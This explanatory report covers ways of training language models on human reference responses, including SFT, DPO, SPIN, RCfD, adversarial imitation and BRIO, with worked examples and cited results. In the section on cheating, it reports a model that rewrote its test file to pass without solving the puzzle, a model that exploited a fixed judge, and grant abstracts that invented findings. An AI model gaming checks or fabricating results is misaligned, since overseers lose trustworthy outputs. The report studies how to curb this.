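# Training language models on human reference responses: ranking losses, costs and whether the reference is a ceiling

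## What a reference response is and how models are trained on one

A reference response is an answer, usually written by a person, that shows a language model what a good reply to a prompt looks like. Developers train the model on prompts paired with these answers after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text in general. Pretraining alone does not produce an assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which the untuned version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation starts with George W. Bush, then moves on to Florida's governor, executive orders and plant breeders' rights. A model with further training answers in two sentences and stops. Training on references is the most direct way to teach a model to respond like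 this.

Take a made-up example. The prompt is "Why does ice float on water?", and a person has written this reference:

> Ice floats because it is less dense than water.

Three outputs sampled from a model (candidates, from here on) are:

- Candidate A: "Water expands when it freezes, so ice is less dense than the liquid and floats."
- Candidate B: "Ice floats because it is lighter than water."
- Candidate C: "Ice floats because it is more dense than water."

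Candidate A is better than the reference because it gives the same reason and also explains where the difference in density comes from. Candidate B is imprecise, since an iceberg weighs far more than a glass of water. Candidate C is false. A physics teacher would presumably rank A first, followed by the reference, B and C.

In this report, a person wrote the reference, but in many datasets a stronger model did. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists both kinds: people wrote Dolly's 15,000 examples, while language models produced UltraChat's 1.5 million. According to Lambert, human-written datasets of as few as 10,000 examples were state of the art soon after ChatGPT came out, but large synthetic ones now work best on most tasks. Results obtained with one kind of reference may therefore not carry over to the other.

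### Supervised fine-tuning

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in a response and the result is the sequence likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the response as a whole. For a prompt $x$, a response $y$ of $T$ tokens and a model with parameters $\theta$:

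$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If each word is one token and the model gives every word a probability of 0.5, the nine-word reference has a likelihood of $0.5^9$, about 0.002. Candidate A has fifteen words, so it is 64 times less likely. Shorter answers therefore tend to have higher raw likelihoods, so people who compare likelihoods often divide the log-likelihood by some function of the length.

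Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to make the reference likely. Its loss is the negative log-probability of the reference's tokens. With $y^*$ for the reference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\log P_\theta(y^* \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1})$$

In the example, the loss starts at $9 \ln 2$, about 6.2, and falls as the nine probabilities rise towards one. Lambert notes that this is the same loss used in pretraining, except that developers mask out the prompt's tokens so that the model learns to answer questions rather than predict them.

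This loss is limited because it uses only one answer. Most datasets for language generation have a single target per prompt (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022, *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*). If there were hundreds of human answers to the question about ice, their relative frequencies could teach the model how probable each kind of answer should be. With only one, SFT raises that answer's probability and takes probability away from everything else, good or bad, without using candidates A, B and C in the calculation.

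Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BRIO*, a paper on summarisation, push this to the limit: a model with zero SFT loss would give zero probability to every answer except the reference, and the target carries no information about the order of two imperfect ones. Real models do not reach zero loss, and they generalise from other prompts, so a fine-tuned model may well find A more probable than C. But nothing in the loss for this prompt rewards it for doing so. (Whether this also stops a model from becoming better than its references is a separate and more contested matter.)

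Label smoothing, a common fix, moves a small share $\beta$ of the target probability away from the correct token and spreads it evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. After "Ice floats because it is", the word "less" then has a target of $1-\beta$, and "more" has the same small target as "Tuesday". The softer target still contains no comparison between answers.

SFT also creates a mismatch between training and use, called exposure bias. During SFT the model predicts each word from the reference's earlier words, but in use it predicts from the words it has written itself. Once it has written "Ice floats because it is more", it has to continue as best it can from a partial sentence that this training example never covered.

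### Training on comparisons

The main alternative to a reference is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. If a labeller compares candidates A and C and prefers A, the record reads "A preferred, C rejected". The labeller doesn't write a response, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) say in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. A reference can also be one of the two responses in a pair. If it is paired with candidate A, the reference should be the rejected response.

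A reward model turns a pile of preference pairs into a scoring function. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, $r(x, y)$, for a prompt and a response. Developers mostly fit it under the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers one response depends only on the difference between two scores. Writing $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one:

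$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over all the pairs. If candidate A scores 2 and candidate C scores 0, the probability that the judge picks A is 88%. Scores of 102 and 100 would give the same probability, since only the difference matters. The finished reward model scores new outputs without a reference.

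Policy-gradient training puts the scores to use. ("Policy" is the word in reinforcement learning for the model in training.) The model samples outputs, something scores them, and an update makes the high scorers more probable. In its simplest form the update follows

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, $R$ the score of a sampled output and $b$ a baseline such as the average score. Give candidates A, B and C the scores 2, 1 and 0, with 1 as the baseline, and the update pushes A up, pushes C down and takes nothing from B. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) are two widely used versions; they differ mainly in how they estimate how much better than average an output is and in how they keep each update small. The score need not come from a reward model. It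 can also be a similarity reward, a number that rises with the output's closeness to a reference.

Most recipes subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts from a frozen earlier copy. The penalty is $\beta$ (unrelated to the one in label smoothing) times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on outputs like those it was trained on, and because the model may otherwise collapse to a single high-scoring answer.

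Their own method, direct preference optimization (DPO), drops both the reward model and the sampling during training. The derivation starts from the penalised objective, which has a known optimum: the best model gives each response a probability proportional to $P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy. Solve that for the reward and it equals $\beta \log \big(P(y \mid x) / P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a Bradley-Terry comparison of two responses to the same prompt, the extra term cancels. So the language model's own probabilities can stand in for the reward, and the loss for one pair becomes

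$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

If training starts from the frozen copy, both ratios are initially 1 and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69, for every pair. The loss falls as candidate A's ratio rises relative to candidate C's. This can happen while both candidates become less probable, if C's probability falls by a larger factor, whereas the SFT loss falls only if the reference becomes more probable.

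Researchers usually report the results as a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one system's output to another's. With 60 wins, 30 losses and 10 ties in 100 prompts, and a tie counted as half a win, the win rate is 65%. The judge may be a person or a language model. Lambert reproduces the judge's instructions from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. The judge model reads a question and two answers, gives a short explanation and ends with a verdict for one side or a tie. It is told not to let the length of the answers affect its verdict, but length bias is common enough that AlpacaEval, a similar test, corrects for it. Sometimes researchers compare the model's answers with the human references themselves. A win rate above 50% then means that the judge prefers the model's answer more often than the human one, but it doesn't measure how much better the winning answers are.

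### Measuring closeness to a reference

Several methods require a score for how close an output is to the reference, and the usual measures all come from evaluating translations and summaries.

ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), which Lin introduced in *ROUGE* (2004), counts the units that a machine summary shares with human ones. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced in *Bleu* (2002), instead measures the share of the candidate's word sequences, typically one to four words long, that also occur in the reference. Each sequence in the reference can match only once, and a penalty lowers the scores of very short outputs. *METEOR* (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005) matches single words more loosely, so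 "running" can match "run" and a word can match its synonym.

BERTScore drops exact matching altogether. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, run both texts through BERT, a pretrained language model that turns each token into a vector depending on its context. With vectors $u_1, \dots, u_m$ for the reference and $v_1, \dots, v_n$ for the candidate, all of length one, recall is

$$R = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j}\; u_i^{\top} v_j$$

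Recall $R$ matches each reference token to the most similar candidate token and averages the similarities. Precision $P$ does the same in the other direction, and the final score is the F1 measure, $2PR/(P+R)$. The score was designed to recognize paraphrases. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", both BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" above the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars".

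Plain word overlap is simple enough to do by hand. Candidate A has fifteen words, and eight of them occur in the reference: water, it, ice, is, less, dense, than, floats. Its precision is 8/15 and its recall 8/9, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The same sum for the other two candidates:

| Candidate | Quality | Matching words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | better than the reference | 8 of 15 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
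| B | loose | 7 of 8 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| C | false | 8 of 9 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

This order is the exact reverse of the correct one. Recall alone does not separate the best answer from the false one, and precision lowers A's score further because the explanation that makes A better consists of words that the reference lacks. BERTScore might not penalize candidate C much either, since eight of its nine words have an identical match in the reference.

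This example was designed to make overlap fail, with one short reference and a single word that reverses the meaning. Overlap does far better when averaged over many sentences. Zhang and colleagues compared the measures with human judgments of whole translation systems. For translation into English, BLEU's correlation with those judgments was about 0.97 or higher for six of seven source languages, and the correlation for BERTScore's F1 was higher still on those six, at roughly 0.99. For Turkish, with only five systems to compare, the correlations were 0.50 for BERTScore's F1 and 0.66 for BLEU. These figures are for translation, where the source text fixes most of what a good output can contain. An open question leaves much more room for a good answer that looks nothing like the reference.

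### "Reference" and "calibration"

A reference response is a text, which makes it different from a reference model, the frozen copy of the model that supplies $P_{\text{ref}}$ in the KL penalty and in DPO. The reference model contains no target answer. A single training run can use both, rewarding closeness to the reference response and penalizing distance from the reference model. The frozen copy is typically the model as it stood after SFT, so reference responses may have shaped it.

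Zhao and colleagues call a model's sequence likelihoods calibrated if better answers get higher probability, so that A is more probable than B, and B more probable than C. More commonly, calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, so about 70% of the answers it labels "70% sure" should be right. A model could rank the three candidates perfectly and still be far too confident in its answers about ice.

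### Four views of the reference

People who train models disagree about what a reference is for. SFT trains the model to match it. BRIO and the sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) of Zhao and colleagues use it to rank the model's own outputs, then train the model to make closer outputs more probable than distant ones. Others would replace references with comparisons, arguing that a person can recognise the best answer without being able to write it. Some would keep the reference but show it to a judge, a language model that reads the outputs alongside it and can decide that one of them is better.

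These views differ on three questions. The first is mathematical and asks whether a model that reached the optimum of each training objective would write the reference or something like candidate A. The second is how often the one human answer in the dataset is better than what the model can already produce. The third is cost, since someone has to write a reference, while a comparison only requires choosing between two existing answers.

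## The view that a model should match the reference

Anyone who remembers some school physics can see that candidate A is better than the reference about ice. The case for matching depends on prompts where the better answer is much harder to recognise. For example, someone might ask whether two drugs are safe to take together, and a pharmacist's answer might include a warning about kidney function. A rater without medical training may mistake the warning for padding and prefer a shorter answer that omits it. A model trained on the rater's choices learns to drop the warning, while one that matches the pharmacist keeps it, even if nobody involved in the training knows why it matters.

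Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) give a milder example in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. A fine-tuned model was asked how most commuters in Southampton travel, and it answered that 55% use cars, 23% use public transport, 12% cycle and 10% walk. The reference opens with a disclaimer that it has no current data and then names buses. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model made up the percentages, but a rater who didn't look them up could easily prefer the more precise answer.

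Matching also leaves less room to exploit a flawed reward. Training that only maximises a score reinforces outputs that score well for bad reasons, whereas training that rewards resemblance to good answers gives odd outputs less reward. Matching also suits personal writing, where the author's own text is right by definition. If the task is to write the headline that a particular journalist would write, that journalist's headline is the correct answer even if raters prefer another.

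In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) note that expert answers are abundant in many fields where no program can check an answer. They give the example of highly upvoted answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

SFT is the simplest way to match these answers, but exposure bias limits it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview, classes SFT as behaviour cloning, which means copying the expert's choice at every step. It cites a result that the bound on the cloned model's shortfall grows with the square of the number of steps. For example, suppose a model makes an error on one token in 10,000 and never recovers. The expected number of tokens written after an error is about 0.5 in a 100-token answer and about 50 in a 1,000-token answer, a hundredfold increase for ten times the length. Most of the methods below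 address this by training the model on its own outputs, with the references as the standard.

### Self-play fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues' method, SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), starts from a model that has already gone through SFT and reuses the same dataset. In each round, the current model writes its own response $y'$ to every prompt. The response and the reference $y^*$ form a preference pair, in which the reference always wins. Training on these pairs produces a new model, which then writes the losing responses for the next round. With $P_{\theta_t}$ for the model at the start of the round, the loss is

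$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda \log \frac{P_\theta(y^* \mid x)}{P_{\theta_t}(y^* \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{P_\theta(y' \mid x)}{P_{\theta_t}(y' \mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \ell(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$$

Since $\ell(z)$ equals $-\log \sigma(z)$, this is the DPO loss with the reference as the preferred response and $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. SPIN differs from DPO in that nobody judges the pairs and the frozen copy changes every round. SPIN cannot record that an output was better than the reference, so if the model samples candidate A, the reference is still treated as the preferred response, and training makes A less probable relative to it.

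Training stops when the model's answers have the same distribution as the references. To see why, suppose the two distributions are equal. Then $y^*$ and $y'$ are two draws from the same source, so the expression inside $\ell$ averages zero for any new model. Because $\ell$ is convex, the average loss can't fall below $\ell(0) = \ln 2$, and leaving the model unchanged gives exactly that loss. Chen and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the distributions differ, then for a suitable $\lambda$ some other model has a lower loss. The theorem assumes that the model can reproduce the reference distribution exactly.

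A second theorem gives the best possible result of a single round, again for a flexible enough model:

$$P_{\theta_{t+1}}(y \mid x) \propto P_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{P_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Here $P_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution the references come from. Before rescaling, if $\lambda = 2$ and the model gives a probability of 1% to an answer that 4% of reference writers would give, that probability rises to 2%. If the model gives an answer 4% and only 1% of the writers would give it, its probability falls to 2%. With $\lambda = 1$, the model would match the reference distribution after one round.

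So the target is the whole population of answers that the writers might have given, and not only the one text in the dataset. If one expert in twenty would write something like candidate A, a perfectly trained model writes it 5% of the time. But it has no reason to go above 5%, however good A is. Chen and colleagues draw the same conclusion in their discussion of limitations, where they write that a fixed human target "inherently imposes a ceiling on the performance" of the model. They suggest a target that changes during training as a way past it. (Imitators can sometimes outperform individual teachers anyway, for instance when the teachers' mistakes cancel out.)

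The experiments started with a version of Mistral-7B already trained with SFT on UltraChat200k, a set of 200,000 dialogues. SPIN used 50,000 prompts from the same set and raised the model's average on the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points and the second 1.32, with progressively smaller gains after that. The MT-Bench score rose from 5.94 to 6.78. Two more passes of ordinary SFT raised the leaderboard average by no more than a point. DPO on about 62,000 pairs rated by GPT-4 did about as well as SPIN's first round and worse than its second.

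These gains are from early 2024 and are weak evidence about references written by people. Chen and colleagues call their UltraChat data human-annotated, but OpenAI's Turbo models wrote the dialogues. The 7B model was learning from a stronger one, so it presumably had a lot of room to improve before matching the references. The leaderboard also doesn't compare the model's answers with the references; it tests general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

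### Aiming for the reference's score

Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, keep the reward model and change the goal. Their method is reward calibration from demonstrations (RCfD), where a demonstration is what this report calls a reference. The reward model scores both the output and the reference, and training pushes the two scores together:

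$$R_{\text{RCfD}}(x, y) = -\big(r(x, y) - r(x, y^*)\big)^2$$

If candidates A, B and C again score 2, 1 and 0, and the reference scores 1.5, then A and B both receive −0.25 and C receives −2.25. A, the better answer, receives no more than B, the imprecise one, because each is half a point from the target.

RCfD deliberately limits the model's score to that of the reference, and the limit worked as intended in a summarisation experiment. The references scored 4.14 on average. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same reward model reached 5.64, while RCfD stopped at 4.17. RCfD penalises the squared difference from the reference's score, so for a prompt whose reference scores 4.14, an output at 5.64 would receive $-(1.5)^2 = -2.25$, the same as an output at 2.64.

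Giving up reward on purpose is meant to prevent reward over-optimization, in which further training raises the score but makes the text worse. Rita and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training Llama 2 7B to continue Wikipedia articles, rewarding text to which a frozen language model assigned high probability. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached an average log-likelihood of −0.19 per token over 300 tokens, or a typical token probability of 83%. This was higher than the real articles' score, but the text was repetitive and unnatural. With the real continuation as the reference, RCfD came within about 1% of the articles' average score and produced correct text.

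The results were similar for film reviews. The reward came from a classifier that scores how positive a review is, and the references were positive IMDB reviews. Without any constraint, the model got almost perfect scores from the classifier but a naturalness score close to zero from a Llama 70B judge. RCfD's reviews were about as natural as an SFT model's and more often positive. A KL penalty could also prevent the collapse, but only at the right strength, which Rita and colleagues had to find by trial, whereas in RCfD the reference sets the stopping point in advance.

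The summarisation results support the method less strongly, because there was no over-optimisation to prevent. The judge gave the summaries from ordinary reinforcement learning 0.98 for naturalness and 1.00 for factuality, against 0.97 and 0.99 for RCfD. These references were also machine-generated, each chosen by annotators from a pair of summaries. RCfD matched them only in what the reward model measured. Its summaries averaged 138 tokens, while the references had about 40, and the gap closed only when Rita and colleagues added length as a second score to match.

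Limiting the score does not necessarily limit quality. The judge gave the references 0.80 for naturalness and 0.91 for factuality, well below RCfD's summaries. If those ratings are right, a model can receive the same reward as the references and still write better summaries.

### Adversarial imitation

SPIN and RCfD fix in advance how to compare an output with a reference, while adversarial imitation learns the comparison. A second network, the critic, trains to distinguish reference answers from the model's answers, and it keeps changing as the model changes. The model trains to produce answers that the critic classifies as references.

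If the critic sees equal numbers of both kinds, the best estimate it can give of the probability that an answer is a reference is

$$D^*(x, y) = \frac{P_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{data}}(y \mid x) + P_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write stories that a language-model judge would prefer to human ones from Reddit. More than half of the model's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. Suppose a critic sees only a story's tone and scores the story by the probability that a human wrote it. If the model's share of ominous stories is taken as exactly half, the critic gives an ominous story $0.1/(0.1+0.5)$, about 0.17, and any other story $0.9/(0.9+0.5)$, about 0.64. With this score as the reward, the model gains by writing fewer ominous stories until they make up 10% of its output, at which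 point both kinds score 0.5. In theory, the game between model and critic therefore ends at the reference distribution, as SPIN does.

Cai and colleagues built a version called RARO for models that reason before answering. One language model both answers questions and acts as the critic. As the critic, it sees a question with an expert's answer and a model's answer, reasons about them, and either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer, and the answering model earns 1 if the critic picks its answer instead. Each role also earns a smaller reward for a tie.

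The pairing and the tie option are both meant to keep training stable. A critic that sees one answer at a time has nothing to compare it with, and once the model is nearly as good as the expert, the critic's verdicts become random guesses. One tie reward that Cai and colleagues tried was 0.55. With that reward, a critic that can do no better than chance receives 0.5 on average by guessing and 0.55 by declaring a tie. A critic that also saw answers from earlier in training was less likely to forget past tricks. On mathematics problems, a 1.5B model scored 41.3% with the full method, 38.6% without ties and 36.9% without the pairwise comparison.

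Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, went back to scoring one answer at a time, but made the critic a separate model that can be much larger than the one in training. Its estimated probability that an answer is a reference is the only reward. Both groups ran tests on problems with checkable answers, which lets them compare imitation with reinforcement learning on a checker's verdicts. The figures are percentages on held-out problems, with the largest critic that Bou and colleagues list for each task:

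| Task | Source | SFT | Adversarial imitation | Reward from a checker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make 24 from four numbers | Cai and colleagues | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| Mathematics problems (7B model) | Cai and colleagues | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Four-digit multiplication | Bou and colleagues | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| Arithmetic puzzles in code | Bou and colleagues | 44.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| Molecular formulas | Bou and colleagues | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |

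The multiplication row is the most striking. The references contain only the final product, so SFT presumably trains the model to write about eight digits without working them out. Adversarial imitation judges only the answer, which leaves the model free to reason first. In the last row, where the model converts a text notation for molecules into a formula, plain SFT is clearly the best of the three, and Bou and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning matters less there. They also trained the adversarial models for longer than the ones with a checker, so it is safer to conclude from rows three and four that adversarial imitation matches training with a checker than that it beats it.

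Cai and colleagues also compared RARO with a method very close to SPIN, three rounds of DPO in which the expert's answer is always preferred to the model's own. On the mathematics problems, this method lowered the 7B model's score from 44.2% before any training to 36.9%, while RARO reached 57.5% with the same expert answers. SPIN's gains may have depended on its particular data and tests.

In the one open-ended task, Cai and colleagues had GPT-5 compare the models' poems with expert human poems. The 7B model won 25.0% of the comparisons after RARO and 5.9% after SFT. Poems as good as the experts' would win about half, so even the RARO model's poems were still well below the references.

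#### Does matching prevent cheating?

The best evidence that matching the reference curbs exploitation of a flawed reward comes from Damani and colleagues. In one of their tasks, the model must solve an arithmetic puzzle in code and return the solution with a test file. The reward comes from running that file, so a model can pass by rewriting the test without solving the puzzle. Training on this reward alone led to cheating in over 96% of cases, and KL penalties of two strengths didn't help. When Damani and colleagues multiplied the reward by a critic's probability that the output was a reference, the cheating rate fell to 1% and the share of puzzles the model really solved rose from 20% to 60%.

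Cheating appeared briefly around step 30. Damani and colleagues say it stopped because, once many outputs cheated, the critic learned to recognise cheating as a sign that the model had written the output, and the product of the two rewards dropped towards zero. A KL penalty may be less effective against cheating because it works token by token, and a cheating answer can reuse most of the tokens of an honest one.

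The references in this task came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and 10% of them also cheated. In theory, a model that matched them perfectly would have cheated at the same rate, so the result is better than the objective requires. If most of the references had been dishonest, the critic would presumably have encouraged cheating.

The same approach worked with human references. On a set of bug fixes by programmers, training on unit tests alone produced a model that rewrote whole programs. Adding the critic kept the edits about as small as the human ones, and the share of bugs fixed rose from 50% to 65%. Training with the critic alone did not raise that share, since the critic had learned what a human fix looks like but not whether it works.

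This seems to conflict with Bou and colleagues' results, where a critic was enough. The critic's size is probably part of the explanation. Damani and colleagues' critics started as copies of the model in training, and on Bou and colleagues' coding puzzles the model reached 71.8% with a 1.7B critic and 87.8% with a 32B critic. A product or formula also leaves little room for style, so the critic can soon judge only by correctness.

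A fixed judge is easier to exploit than one trained alongside the model, even when it is given a reference. Bou and colleagues trained a model to write abstracts of research papers, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as a fixed judge that was given each abstract alongside a real biomedical one. The reward kept rising, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. With a critic that trained alongside it, the model wrote almost only biomedical abstracts, and they stayed about as varied as at the start.

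#### Looking like an expert

Bou and colleagues' hardest test was writing an abstract for a US National Institutes of Health grant from its title alone. The references were the abstracts of grants funded in the 2026 fiscal year. People who had a biomedical PhD, or were working towards one, saw a real abstract and a generated one and had to pick the generated one. They were wrong 55% of the time with the trained model, 44% with the same model before training and 37% with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of three frontier models. A panel of five language models was wrong less often, at 35% for the trained model and 4% or less for the rest.

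This supports the first argument for matching in one way. If trained biologists can't tell the model's abstracts from the experts', their preferences between them probably contain little information about the remaining differences, and the language models detected many that the biologists missed. But the model had only a title to work from, and its later abstracts base their hypotheses on invented "preliminary findings". The real abstracts presumably describe real results. The critic saw only the title and the abstract, so it couldn't check whether the findings were real. Bou and colleagues propose to give real results to both the model and the critic next.

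Training can also be unstable. The share of fooled judges rose and fell during the grant experiment. When Damani and colleagues' critic read full stories instead of summaries, it relied heavily on length, and the model's stories swung between long and short. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) leaves the critic untrained, so the critic doesn't change as the model learns. It rewards the model for answers that the critic can't tell from those of a stronger model, and reports gains in several domains, though with only one student model, two critics and 1,000 training questions.

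### Personal writing

The claim that the author's text is right by definition holds best when the task is to write as that author would. It doesn't apply to all personal writing, because someone who asks for help with a cover letter may want a better letter than they would have written.

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, study the first kind of task on nine datasets, which include news headlines, tweets, long answers to questions and explanations of product recommendations. They say that the target user wrote the reference in all nine. Their method leaves the language model, a 7B version of Qwen2.5, as it is. The model sees some of the user's history and writes 64 candidates for each prompt. A small network of 1 to 30 million parameters then learns to predict each candidate's ROUGE-L score against what the user really wrote. It doesn't read the text again,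 but uses the language model's internal representations of the prompt, the user's history and the candidate. For a new prompt there is no reference to compare with, so the network picks the candidate with the highest predicted score. (Using closeness as a reward to train the language model itself is a different method.)

Ma and colleagues first measured the possible gain by selecting whichever of the 64 candidates had the highest ROUGE-L score. The scores kept rising as the number of candidates grew, so the model was already writing some responses closer to the user's than its typical output. General-purpose reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters mostly failed to identify these responses. The best of the four reward models captured at most 23% of the possible gain, and less than 12% on eight of the nine datasets. On long answers, it never did better than taking a single sample. This is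 what the argument from personal writing predicts, because the reward models learned what people in general like.

The small network beat all four on every dataset. An 8B reward model trained on the same ROUGE-L scores beat the small network by 0.019 on the short texts and by less than 0.01 on the rest. The largest version of the small network achieved between 45% and 94% of the reward model's gain.

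On ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1, the chosen texts score roughly 0.15 against the user's own on long answers and between 0.41 and 0.48 on tweets. Since the network was trained on ROUGE-L, Ma and colleagues also scored its choices with BLEU, and it again came first on all nine datasets. This is a meaningful check because the candidate with the highest ROUGE-L score also has the highest BLEU score in only 12% to 37% of cases. But both measures count shared words, so neither can show whether users would recognise the chosen text as their own. Ma and colleagues leave a human study of style to future work.

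## The view that a reference should rank the model's own outputs

Ma and colleagues train a small network to pick among a model's candidates, while other methods train the language model itself, so that its own probabilities determine which candidate is picked. A reference used for ranking doesn't need to be as good as one the model is trained to match. It needs to be good enough that sorting the model's outputs by their closeness to it puts them in roughly the right order, but it doesn't have to be the best possible answer, or even one that the model should ever write.

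The order matters because summarisation systems of the early 2020s mostly used beam search, which extends several partial answers at once, keeps the most probable ones at each step and returns the most probable finished answer. Beam search therefore compares imperfect answers, while SFT only trains the model to make the reference probable. Liu and colleagues tested whether a fine-tuned model still gives better answers higher probability. They took BART, a 400-million-parameter model fine-tuned on news summaries, had it generate several summaries of each article, and kept the two with the highest and lowest ROUGE scores against the human reference. BART gave the better one the higher probability in only 54.80% of cases, where random guessing would give 50%. Training with their method, BRIO, raised this to 79.63%.

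Ranking summaries badly lowers the score considerably. On ROUGE-1, where an exact copy of the reference scores 100, the better summaries averaged 54.0 and the worse ones 33.5. Choosing between them by BART's probabilities gave 44.9, and choosing by BRIO's gave 50.1. Widening the search from 4 beams (partial summaries kept at each step) to 100 lowered BART's score from 44.3 to 42.8, presumably because it turned up more summaries that were both probable and bad. BRIO's score rose from 47.8 to 48.2 over the same range.

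### BRIO

People wrote all the references in Liu and colleagues' three news datasets. The CNN/DailyMail references are the highlights that appeared with each article, the XSum references are the opening sentences of BBC articles, and the New York Times references are abstracts from the newspaper's archive.

Training starts from a model that has already gone through SFT. The model generates 16 candidates for each article with diverse beam search, a variant that penalises candidates for resembling each other. ROUGE against the reference then sorts them from $S_1$, the closest, to $S_{16}$. The model's own score for a candidate is its log-probability divided by a power of its length:

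$$f(S) = \frac{\log P_\theta(S \mid x)}{|S|^{\alpha}}$$

The ranking loss compares every pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BRIO}}(\theta) = \sum_{i<j} \max\big(0,\; f(S_j) - f(S_i) + (j-i)\lambda\big)$$

A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better candidate leads by the required margin, which is $\lambda$ times the difference in their ranks. On CNN/DailyMail, Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 2 and $\lambda$ to 0.001. For 60-token summaries, the formula divides the log-probability by $60^2 = 3{,}600$, so each candidate's log-probability must be at least 3.6 higher than the next one's (about 37 times the likelihood), and the first candidate's must be at least 54 higher than the sixteenth's.

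What the model learns from this loss depends on how the candidates are sorted. Word overlap ranks the three answers about ice in the order C, B, A, so the loss would train the model to give the false answer the highest probability. Any candidate that is better than the reference but worded differently could also be ranked too low.

The full objective adds the SFT loss on the reference, with a weight $\gamma$ on the ranking loss:

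$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \gamma\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{BRIO}}(\theta)$$

The SFT term is there because the ranking loss depends only on differences between candidates. Suppose three candidates of equal length have log-probabilities of −10, −12 and −14. Subtract 50 from each and the ranking loss stays exactly the same, but the model would now almost never write any of them. Nothing in the ranking loss controls where the lost probability goes, and it could go to gibberish that never appeared among the candidates. The SFT loss prevents this by keeping each token of a real answer probable. Liu and colleagues report that a model trained on the ranking loss alone can no longer generate summaries, although it can still choose among those that BART generates. They tried a range of weights on CNN/DailyMail:

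| Weight on the ranking loss ($\gamma$) | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (SFT only) | 44.29 | 21.17 |
| 0.1 | 45.08 | 21.63 |
| 1 | 46.01 | 22.22 |
| 2 | 46.36 | 22.79 |
| 5 | 46.91 | 23.03 |
| 10 | 47.22 | 23.31 |
| 100 | 47.78 | 23.55 |
| 1,000 | 46.83 | 22.17 |
| Ranking loss only, choosing among BART's candidates | 47.28 | 22.93 |

The best weight, 100, favors the ranking loss less than it seems to, because the formula divides that loss's log-probabilities by several thousand. In the last row, a model that only chooses among BART's summaries gets 86% of the ROUGE-1 gain. So most of BRIO's gain on this measure comes from selecting better among summaries BART could already write.

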